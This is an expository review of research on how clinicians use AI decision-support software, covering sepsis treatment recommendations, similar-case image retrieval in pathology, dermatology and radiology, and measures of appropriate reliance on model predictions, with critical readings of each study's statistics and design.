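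In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive-care clinicians, most of them senior. Each decided how to treat four real patients from a research database, the first without software and the other three with it. The software recommended doses derived from the records of 18,143 patients with sepsis. The researchers chose moments when its recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done. The software's explanations became fuller from one patient to the next, and the last version ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had given each to similar patients.

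In a 2026 study, Sivaraman and colleagues accompanied six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals, then interviewed clinicians about the day's hardest cases. They next asked 25 physicians in specialist training after residency to think aloud while working through four complicated sepsis cases. Each physician had software for three of the four cases. For each patient, the software compared embeddings to find the 100 most similar past patients and used them to produce eight kinds of information.

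| Information shown | Main influence on the physicians' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | None observed |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Made them look again at contradictory signs |
| Risk of a bad outcome | High or low: supported an existing plan. Moderate: prompted them to find out more |
| Whether risk differed between treatments | If so, helped them choose. If not, reassured them that either was reasonable |
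| How often similar patients had received a treatment | Supported common choices and raised doubts about rare ones |
| Whether one treatment predominated | If so, drew them towards it. If not, suggested that there was no single right answer |
| Mention of a treatment | Made them consider it |
| A recommended treatment | Accepted, adapted or rejected, sometimes with new reasons |

The researchers combined these in seven displays, and only five or six physicians saw each display for a given patient. The table is therefore better evidence that these influences occur than of how often they occur.

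Both studies fit a rough sequence. A doctor forms her own view of the patient, checks whether the software agrees, and looks for anything that makes this patient different. Then she accepts the suggestion, adjusts it or sets it aside. She may repeat these steps, for example if the prediction surprises her and she goes back to the patient's notes.

### Forming a view first

Doctors generally want to start with the patient. One physician in the 2026 study said of unusual features, "I still want to look through first myself". Another thought a flagged heart rate would have been worth considering only if the first treatment had failed.

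When clinicians form a view of a patient early, the software's recommendation can have little effect on their decision. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study, seven of the 24 clinicians made all their decisions without any visible influence from the software. They were often already confident because of something specific about the patient, such as one patient's youth and healthy heart. In three of their 21 decisions with the software, they never mentioned its recommendation, although it was on the screen.

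Software can still introduce an option the doctor hadn't considered. One patient in the 2026 study, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Every version of the software mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 physicians who had software for his case, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them, while only one of the six without software considered them. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Even if the effect is real, it shows only that mentioning a treatment can prompt a doctor to consider it, and an ordinary checklist might do the same.

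How open a doctor is to such prompts depends on the decision. The teams on rounds told Sivaraman and colleagues that guidelines and hospital rules largely determined how sepsis was treated in the first hours, and that software was unlikely to change much there. They thought it would be more useful for decisions that varied between doctors, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatments as a patient improved. For routine decisions, they mostly wanted it to confirm that they were following the guidelines.

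### Checking for agreement

Physicians usually became more confident in their plan when the software matched it. One who had decided against giving fluids was reassured to see that most clinicians had done the same. Disagreement could affect physicians just as strongly. In four cases, they turned against their own plan after learning that very few others had chosen it. One had intended to stop fluids and give diuretics, then noticed that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another way to reduce the excess fluid. Many physicians hesitated between fluids and vasopressors for a woman in her eighties. All those who saw that most similar patients had received no vasopressors gave her fluids.

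Such counts are weak precedents because they fail the second test. They show what other doctors did but not whether it worked. If 80 of 100 similar patients received fluids, the display would look the same whether fluids had saved or harmed them. The doctors had probably also read the same guidelines, so their 80 choices provide much less evidence than 80 independent opinions would.

When the 2023 software showed how often others had chosen each treatment, four participants found it reassuring, while three worried that it would steer beginners towards common mistakes. "I'm highly suspect of what other people do," one participant said. A count may still be useful as a warning. If almost nobody has chosen the treatment a clinician is about to choose, she has reason to check that she hasn't missed something, even if she then goes ahead.

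Agreement can also raise confidence without improving the decision. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested software that predicts a patient's risk and shows which findings contributed to it. The 16 participants, kidney specialists and obstetricians, felt significantly more confident with the software and found the work less demanding, but their diagnostic accuracy was about the same.

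The information sometimes helped even when it favored no particular treatment. Some physicians in the 2026 study saw that deaths among similar patients did not differ significantly between vasopressor treatments, or that past clinicians had been divided. They concluded that several plans were defensible and chose the one they were used to. This is sensible if the comparison included enough patients to reveal a difference that mattered, but 100 past patients divided among several treatments would often be too few.

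### Looking for a difference

Physicians made good use of information about what set their patient apart from similar patients. One woman in the 2026 study had a history of heart valve disease, which would make it risky to give her a lot of fluid, but her latest heart scan showed no valve problem. Five physicians saw a display that flagged this history as unusual among similar patients. Four of them spent extra time on the contradiction between the history and the scan, concluded that the old problem had resolved, and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without the software gave her more than a litre. The flagged history was a reason for caution, but the physicians treated it as a question to investigate and reached their own answer. Nobody seemed to use the features that she shared with similar patients, although many explanations of predictions consist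 only of such features.

Often the deciding difference isn't in the records. In an example of the fourth test, 11 of the 24 clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study said they would want to examine the patient before deciding. They might raise the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart and shows whether more fluid would help, or look at the heart with ultrasound. Three mentioned how ill the patient looked. One said it wasn't fair to expect an algorithm to be as reliable as a bedside examination when it hadn't been given the results.

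Differences between past patients can reverse a comparison of treatments. For example, doctors give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is very low, and these patients are already more likely to die. Suppose 40 of 100 similar patients received a vasopressor and 12 of them died, while six of the other 60 died. The drug would appear to triple the risk of death, from 10% to 30%, even if it actually lowered that risk.

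| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | 12 of 35 (34%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Other patients | 0 of 5 (0%) | 4 of 55 (7%) |
| All patients | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

In both groups, patients did better with the drug. The overall comparison is misleading because almost everyone who received the drug was already in greater danger. The software in the 2026 study compared how similar patients fared under different treatments. For two of the women, it indicated that giving neither fluids nor vasopressors was best, and many physicians disagreed. The same kind of selection may explain the software's result, because the patients who received neither treatment were probably the least ill. The embedding would have to capture severity almost perfectly to rule that out.

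### Deciding what counts as similar

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, also look for differences, often by comparing images. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, worked with three pathologists over several months to learn what they needed from a similar-image search. The pathologists wanted to see the closest matches from *different* diagnoses, in case they had missed a possible diagnosis. They also wanted to control what counted as similar. A pathologist might want the search to consider inflammation at one moment and ignore it the next.

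Cai and colleagues built three tools for refining searches into the SMILY search program. A pathologist could select part of the image to search with, mark useful results and ask for more like them, or move a slider to ask for results with more or less of a medical feature. One slider was for fused glands, which help distinguish two grades of prostate cancer.

To make a slider for a feature, pathologists marked which images in a sample showed it. The program then found the direction in the embedding that best separated images with the feature from those without it. About 20 marked images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set. Moving the slider adds a multiple of that direction to the embedding of the patient's image, and the program searches for the nearest neighbours of the new point. In a separate test, pathologists who didn't know which results had been adjusted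 saw more of the feature in the adjusted results in 99% of comparisons.

Twelve other pathologists each assessed six prostate images on which colleagues had previously disagreed, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary list of the most similar images. On a seven-point scale, they rated the usefulness of the examples at 4.7 with SMILY and 3.7 with the list, and they rated SMILY's capability at 6.0 and the list's at 4.7. All 12 preferred SMILY. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools, but with so few images the study could only have detected a very large difference.

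The pathologists also used the tools to check whether a strange result was the program's mistake or their own. When the search kept returning a condition that one pathologist hadn't suspected, the pathologist said, "Now I'm questioning myself." They cropped out the part of the image that might have caused the strange results and searched again. If those results disappeared, the program had probably been responding to something irrelevant. The clinician could do the same with the breathless patient's film by cropping out the scanner mark. She would learn more from this than from looking at the five nearest films.

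A clinician who controls the search can increase the apparent support for a diagnosis without any new evidence, as the invented archive of five past patients shows. The breathless patient was at (0.6, 0.5), and two of his three nearest neighbours had pneumonia. Suppose this time that the second number measures how dense a shadow is, and the clinician moves a density slider up by 0.5. The search now starts from (0.6, 1.0), where patient E is, and the three nearest patients become E, A and C, who all had pneumonia. Her patient's film hasn't changed, but the support for pneumonia has risen from two out of three to three out of three because she asked for cases that look more like pneumonia.

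Some of Cai and colleagues' participants took a growing number of matches for their suspected diagnosis as a sign that they were right. One was uneasy about this and wondered how much of the response came from "putting in my subjective interpretation". Cai and colleagues recognise the risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and suggest that software could point out searches the user hasn't tried. Keeping the original neighbours on the screen would also help, since only those could count as a representative sample.

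### Accepting, adjusting or setting aside

Experiments often record whether a doctor followed the software, but doctors treating sepsis frequently followed it only in part. In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues sorted their 24 clinicians into four groups. Seven ignored the software, two accepted at least part of every recommendation, and three either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it. The other 12 did what the researchers call negotiating. The software had no influence on half of the 36 decisions these 12 clinicians made, and in many of the rest they took only part of its advice.

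Some accepted the fluids and refused the vasopressor, or agreed with the treatment but not the dose. One participant described a small recommended volume of fluid as "like sprinkling water on her". Others agreed with both treatments but wanted to give fluids first and add a vasopressor only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. When a dose seemed reasonable, one clinician was glad to leave the exact figure to the software. The 12 negotiators rated the usefulness of its recommendations at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 2.8 among the other participants.

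The physicians in the 2026 study adapted recommendations in similar ways, often by trying a milder treatment first and deciding on a more aggressive one based on how the patient responded. This resembles the reuse step in case-based reasoning. One of the clinicians on rounds said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information", and trying the milder treatment first lets a doctor collect information that neither she nor the software has yet.

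Rejecting a recommendation could be productive too. One physician disagreed with the advice to give a woman neither fluids nor vasopressors. While working out why, the physician arrived at a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease, which was a reason to start vasopressors immediately. Others dismissed what most clinicians had done as a habit of intervening when it would be better to wait. Such reasons are harder to assess. A doctor may be right to give this reason in a particular case, but if she explains every disagreement this way, she has stopped learning from precedents.

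Experience seems to affect how doctors judge a prediction. In Zhu and colleagues' study, senior clinicians examined the data behind the predictions more actively, often to challenge the software's reasoning, while juniors used it mainly to organise their own analysis. Disagreeing with the software did not necessarily reduce their trust if it gave plausible evidence for its prediction.

Doctors sometimes accept only part of a recommendation, which makes it hard to count how often they follow advice. The clinicians in the 2023 study chose exactly the treatment the software recommended in about 42% of decisions, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its recommendation. Fuller explanations led them to rate the software as more useful but didn't raise that percentage. Seeing the software's recommendation did seem to shift some decisions away from what most senior doctors chose unaided. Full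 agreement with that choice fell from 63% to 50%, although the change was not statistically significant. Of the 36 decisions with the software that departed from that choice, only six matched the software's recommendation completely. The other 30 may include both good and bad compromises, but neither study could distinguish them because there is no agreed right answer for treating sepsis.

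## Whether seeing similar cases improves reliance on a prediction

A diagnosis is easier to check than a treatment for sepsis if a biopsy or later tests have shown what the patient had. Researchers can then give clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect predictions, add similar past cases, and see whether the cases help clinicians tell which predictions are correct.

### Why higher accuracy is not enough

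Most experiments report how often readers are right with and without help. Their accuracy can rise just because they defer more often to a model that is better than they are, as with the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study.

Suppose clinicians judge whether each of 1,000 patients has pneumonia, and record a first answer before they see the model's prediction. The clinicians are right on 700 patients and the model is right on 800. Both are right on 600 and both are wrong on 100, so they disagree on the other 300. The model is right on 200 of those and the clinicians are right on 100.

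| | Switched to a right prediction (of 200) | Kept a right answer (of 100) | Right in the end (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 40 | 80 | 720 |
| With similar cases, if clinicians switch more often | 120 | 40 | 760 |
| With similar cases, if clinicians switch more selectively | 100 | 90 | 790 |

In the second row, the only effect of the similar cases is to make clinicians three times as likely to switch, whether or not the model is right. They diagnose 40 more patients correctly, but the hospital could have achieved that by telling them to follow the model more. If the model had been right in only 100 of the 300 disagreements, the same change in behaviour would have led to 40 fewer correct diagnoses. In the third row, clinicians switch less often than in the second and diagnose more patients correctly.

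Appropriate reliance means following predictions that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Measuring it requires the reader's first answer, the prediction and the reader's final answer for each patient. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures based on these.

- **Relative AI reliance** covers patients for whom her first answer was wrong and the prediction right. It is the share for whom she ended up right.
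- **Relative self-reliance** covers patients for whom her first answer was right and the prediction wrong. It is the share for whom she stayed right.

A low figure for the first measure means under-reliance, and a low figure for the second means over-reliance. The two measures are 20% and 80% in the first row of the table, 60% and 40% in the second row, and 50% and 90% in the third. Neither measure accounts for which mistakes do more harm, so a hospital would still want to know how many errors were missed pneumonias.

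### What clinicians do with a bare prediction

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) used these measures with 223 dermatologists, who saw predictions but no explanations. Each dermatologist judged 24 skin lesions by moving a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the model's prediction on the same scale and could move the slider again. They knew the model was about 80% accurate. Five of the 24 predictions were wrong by design.

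| First answer | Prediction | Readings | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by one percentage point, from 63.9% to 64.9% (the article's text gives 63% and 65%). They would have reached 79% by copying the model. Their relative self-reliance was 86% but their relative AI reliance was only 10%, because they mostly kept their first answers, whether right or wrong.

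They also show no sign of having switched answers selectively. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14% of the cases where the prediction was wrong, and a wrong answer to a right one in only 10% of the cases where the prediction could have corrected them. Accuracy still rose because the prediction could have corrected them in more than twice as many cases as it could have misled them.

The scoring exaggerates this a little. An answer in the middle of the scale always counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 70 to 55 after a wrong prediction lost a right answer, while one who moved from 30 to 55 after a right prediction gained nothing. Küper and colleagues also found that people moved about a tenth of the way towards the prediction on average, and very slightly further when it was right.

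Dermatologists who trusted the system more were better at accepting correct predictions but worse at rejecting wrong ones. If similar cases only increased trust, we would expect them to have both effects.

Other clinicians have been easier to mislead. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients much like the breathless man. The patients were in hospital with acute respiratory failure, possibly caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The clinicians read each patient's history, examination findings, blood results and chest radiograph. For a set of conditions on which the model's predictions were nearly all wrong, they chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the predictions and 50% with them.

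### Similar images shown to lay people

The largest comparison of similar cases with predictions alone is about skin disease. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 12 photographs each to 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, who were randomly assigned to one of four displays. One display gave only the prediction and the model's confidence, and the others included a heat map, three similar images or a written explanation.

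GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, generated the written explanations. The researchers told it the diagnostic model's prediction and asked it to explain why, so it gave reasons for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

The lay people had to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 predictions, 10 of which were right. With help, their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change for each display in percentage points.

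| Display | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, similar images improved results by 2.3 points when the model was right and worsened them by 2.4 points when it was wrong. They improved results overall because each person saw five right predictions for every wrong one. If people had reacted the same way to a model that was right half the time, similar images would have had no advantage.

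One would expect this if similar images simply made people follow the model more, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Overall, people scored 1.5 points higher with similar images than with the bare prediction (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 5.0). Only the written explanations significantly widened the gap between performance with right and wrong predictions, compared with the bare prediction (P = 0.035). The data therefore don't establish that similar images increased over-reliance, but they also don't suggest that the images helped lay people spot errors.

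Most of the overall improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The model mostly stopped people from mistaking moles for cancer, and did not noticeably help them find cancers they would have missed.

### What the labels on the similar images allowed

Xu and colleagues say the similar images had the same label as the prediction. When the model wrongly predicted melanoma, a participant would therefore have seen three real melanomas. As in the invented archive of five patients, she could not have detected the error from the labels, because they were chosen to match the prediction. The only possible sign was a visible difference between those images and the one she was judging, and lay people may not know which differences matter.

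As described, the experiment tested similar cases as support for a prediction the software had already made. It did not test showing people the nearest cases regardless of diagnosis, or the nearest case with each diagnosis, which Liu and colleagues preferred for neutral decision support.

However, there is some doubt about whether the images were selected by label, as described. According to the account of the method, the software chose the three training images with the closest embeddings, two with the patient's skin tone and one with the opposite. Selection by label isn't mentioned. Without it, some participants would have seen images that contradicted the prediction. The result would then be more discouraging for precedents, because even images that could contradict the prediction would have failed to protect people from the model's errors.

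### Similar images shown to physicians and medical students

The physicians had a much harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, such as Lyme disease, that doctors often miss on dark skin. The model was correct about 79% of the time, while the physicians' first diagnosis without help was correct only 11.5% of the time.

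| Display | Gain in accuracy of the first diagnosis | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 25.8 points | 16.8 to 34.9 |
| Heat map | 21.6 points | 12.7 to 30.5 |
| Similar images | 21.0 points | 11.2 to 30.7 |
| Written explanation | 17.7 points | 9.0 to 26.4 |

Among physicians, the displays rank in the opposite order from the lay experiment, with the bare prediction first. None of the other displays differed significantly from it, however, so this doesn't establish that physicians do best without explanations. Similar images did 4.9 points worse than the bare prediction, with an interval from 18.2 points worse to 8.4 points better. The ranking also changes if a correct diagnosis anywhere in the physician's list counts. Heat maps then come first, with a gain of 48.8 points, and similar images are almost level with the bare prediction (43.8 and 45.0).

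When the model was wrong, none of the displays changed the physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise made them resilient to its errors. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that physicians benefited "irrespective of AI accuracy", although the gains came from the cases where the model was right.

The evidence for resilience to wrong predictions is thin, because physicians probably had few correct first answers that a wrong prediction could change. Only about half of the participants answered before seeing the prediction, which leaves roughly 19 physicians per display. Each saw two or three wrong predictions, for a total of about 48 per display. If their first answers were right in 11.5% of those cases, only five or six correct answers per display could have been changed by a wrong prediction. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians started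 at 62% accuracy, and wrong predictions did reduce it.

The three answer spaces may also have protected the physicians, because one who doubted a prediction could put it second and keep her own diagnosis first. Physicians probably did this often, since accuracy across the whole list rose by 43.5 points on average, about twice as much as for the first diagnosis. A clinician in an emergency department can also list several diagnoses, but she still has to decide whether to give antibiotics.

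If the physicians relied on the model inappropriately, they mainly followed it too little. About a third of their first diagnoses were right with help, and copying the model would have more than doubled that share.

The medical students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the model more, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence that expertise matters than the comparison with lay people, who did a different task. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on images the model also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (P = 0.037).

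But someone can meet that definition without deferring to the model. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting two difficult images wrong. If those were the two images on which the model was wrong, she would count as deferential. Less skilled readers are more likely to be misclassified in this way, which may explain part of the difference between students and physicians. It may also partly explain why deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any predictions.

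### Whether the prediction should come first or second

The order in which a clinician sees the flag and the radiograph might matter as much as the display. If she sees the flag first, she may look for pneumonia and stop when she finds something like it. If she has already committed to an answer before seeing the flag, she may be reluctant to abandon it.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half of each group to answer first and then see the prediction. The other half saw the prediction with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the prediction hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in both halves. Lay people who answered first did 0.5 points better and physicians who answered first did 2.0 points worse, but both differences could easily be chance.

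The abstract nevertheless reports that showing predictions first led to worse outcomes when the model was wrong. The main evidence is the share of deferential participants, which was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among lay people when the prediction came first. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, when they saw written explanations. Neither result was statistically significant, and the definition of deference has the weakness already described.

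The comparison also changed two things at once, because only people who answered first could see the prediction when they gave their final answer. Hiding it seems to have made little difference, since people who had seen the prediction first scored about the same before and after it disappeared. By then they may have adopted the model's answer as their own.

Xu and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. The general risk of anchoring (giving too much weight to whatever one sees first) supports this more than their own results do. Answering first did not significantly reduce anyone's final accuracy, and a hospital that records first answers can calculate whether its clinicians rely on the model appropriately. Answering first would take some time, though, which matters when the patient is struggling to breathe.

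A more drastic option is to withhold doubtful predictions. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 134 of their clinicians. When a prediction was likely to mislead, these clinicians instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. This partly restored their accuracy, but they failed to treat a condition the patient had more often than clinicians working without AI did. Some may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, whereas a real system would have to estimate which ones were likely to mislead.

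### Reference films for checking a prediction

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, designed a display to encourage checking, which shows the model's diagnosis beside four chest radiographs on which physicians have confirmed that diagnosis. The software must retrieve suitable radiographs, and the reader must then judge whether they match her patient's. The design follows Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

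The first of these two factors offers little protection against a wrong diagnosis. If the model mistakes a mass for a collapsed lung, the software retrieves four films that do show collapsed lungs, and only the reader can notice the mistake. The films are also typical examples of the diagnosis, so they are closer to prototypes than to precedents chosen for their resemblance to the patient.

Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, read 12 films each and chose from 14 possible findings. They read three films without help, three with the model's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional heat map, and three with the diagnosis and reference films. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right two-thirds of the time.

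| Display | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and reference films | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Solomon and colleagues say their method produced the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but that figure covers only cases where the model was right. The last column combines cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, in the proportions they used. On that basis, the diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 14 points over unaided reading, and adding reference films raised it by about 3 more.

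When the model was wrong, physicians did no better or worse with reference films than with the diagnosis alone, although the films were meant to help them catch errors. The confidence intervals are about 30 points wide, so the study could have missed a useful benefit or a serious harm. The cases that the model got wrong were also harder for people, who diagnosed only 24% of them correctly without help. Physicians who had help did not record an answer before seeing it, so nobody can tell how many of their errors came from following the model.

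Some of the more striking results come from small groups. When the model was right, radiologists were right 65% of the time with reference films and 60% with the diagnosis alone. Twenty-five radiologists read about 50 films that the model got right with each display, so the difference is two or three films.

When physicians had little confidence in their answer, they were right about 30% of the time with reference films and 15% with the diagnosis alone. Solomon and colleagues suggest that reference films are especially useful to uncertain physicians. However, the physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display. If the films made some of them doubt correct answers, those answers would have moved into the low-confidence group and raised its accuracy without improving any diagnoses.

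### Retrieved images that could disagree

The most impressive improvement comes from the smallest study, *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023). One experienced dermatologist and eight residents each sorted 100 images of skin lesions into seven categories. After a day's break, they sorted the same images again, this time rotated by 180 degrees and shown with the six most similar images from a labelled collection. Their average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%.

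The researchers had tried to improve the retrieval by giving the network a heat map of its own classification along with the image. The nearest image then came from the right category 84% of the time, compared with 77% for an ordinary network. The readers didn't see the maps, and none of them used the ordinary network's results, so the experiment can't show whether the better retrieval helped them.

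Each of the six retrieved images had a coloured border that indicated its true diagnosis, so readers could see when the diagnoses differed. A reader who saw three melanomas and three harmless moles would know that the resemblance did little to settle the diagnosis. This display is closer to a fair search for precedents than those in the other two experiments.

But the coloured borders also gave readers a prediction. The most common diagnosis among the six images was right 89% of the time, so readers could have improved greatly by counting colours without comparing any lesions. Two readers, the dermatologist and the best resident, did better than this majority vote, while the other seven would have improved by copying it. A group that saw only the majority vote would have shown whether the images themselves added anything, but the experiment didn't include one.

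Another shortcut was to call every image a harmless mole. Almost 80% of the test images were harmless moles, so this would have scored close to 80%, well above the average without help. Readers wrongly diagnosed melanoma 171 times before they saw the retrieved images and 81 times afterwards. Some of that improvement may reflect better comparisons, but seeing so many harmless moles would also have taught readers how common they were.

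Readers corrected 224 of the 340 initially wrong answers and changed only 20 of the 560 initially right answers to wrong ones. Gassner and colleagues take this as a sign that the retrieved images did not lead to overconfident mistakes. The confidence ratings support this interpretation, since they rose from 3.35 to 4.03 out of 5 for right answers but only from 2.72 to 2.90 for wrong ones.

A low number of spoiled answers is less reassuring when the advice is usually right. The majority vote was wrong about only 97 of the 900 images, and 12 of the 20 spoiled answers matched the majority vote. Nobody reported how many of those 97 images the readers had got right at first. Twelve spoiled answers would mean that readers rejected most of the bad advice if they had started with 60 right answers, but that they accepted most of it if they had started with 15.

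Some answers would also have changed without any help, because people don't always classify a difficult image the same way twice. The retrieved images always came in the second session, as the explanations did in Chanda and colleagues' experiments, so the study can't separate the effect of the images from that of practice.

### Why the results differ

No experiment combined all the features needed to answer the question.

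| Study | Readers who saw similar or reference cases | Compared with the prediction alone? | First answer before help? | Could the cases disagree with one another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | About a quarter of 1,096 | Yes | For half | Apparently not |
| Solomon and colleagues | 69 | Yes | No | No |
| Gassner and colleagues | 9 | No | Yes, a day earlier | Yes |

The studies seem to conflict much less when all their gains are measured against no help. The 22.7-point gain in Gassner and colleagues' study was measured this way. By the same measure, similar images added 21.0 points for the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study, and reference films added about 17 in Solomon and colleagues'. In those last two studies, the prediction alone produced most or all of the gain, and it may well have done much the same for the nine dermatology readers.

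The other possibility is that retrieved cases help more when they can contradict the prediction, which gives the reader a reason to doubt it. But the only experiment that used such cases lacked the comparison that could confirm this, and it also differed from the other experiments in its readers, categories and procedure.

Differences between readers are equally hard to interpret. Lay people lost accuracy when the model was wrong and physicians didn't, but the lay people started at 70% with two answers to choose from, while the physicians started at 11.5% with three spaces to fill. Comparing students with physicians is fairer and suggests that experts defer less. But experts don't always defer appropriately. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists deferred very little and gained only one point from a model much more accurate than they were.

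None of the three experiments with similar or reference cases gave readers the patient's history or let them examine the patient. This probably made the images seem more important than they would be in a clinic. It also removed the main reason for showing precedents to clinicians, who can spot differences between patients that the images don't show. Jabbour and colleagues supplied clinical information of this kind, but they tested only predictions.

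A better experiment would give clinicians full case notes, record their first answer, and then randomly assign them to see the prediction alone, the prediction with similar cases that share its label, or the prediction with the nearest cases whatever their labels. It would need many clinicians, because over-reliance can be seen only when the first answer is right and the prediction is wrong, which happened in about 11% of readings in Küper and colleagues' data. Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 30% to 20% would take about 290 such readings for each display, and so about 2,700 readings per display overall. At 24 cases per clinician, each display would need at least 114 clinicians, and somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike.
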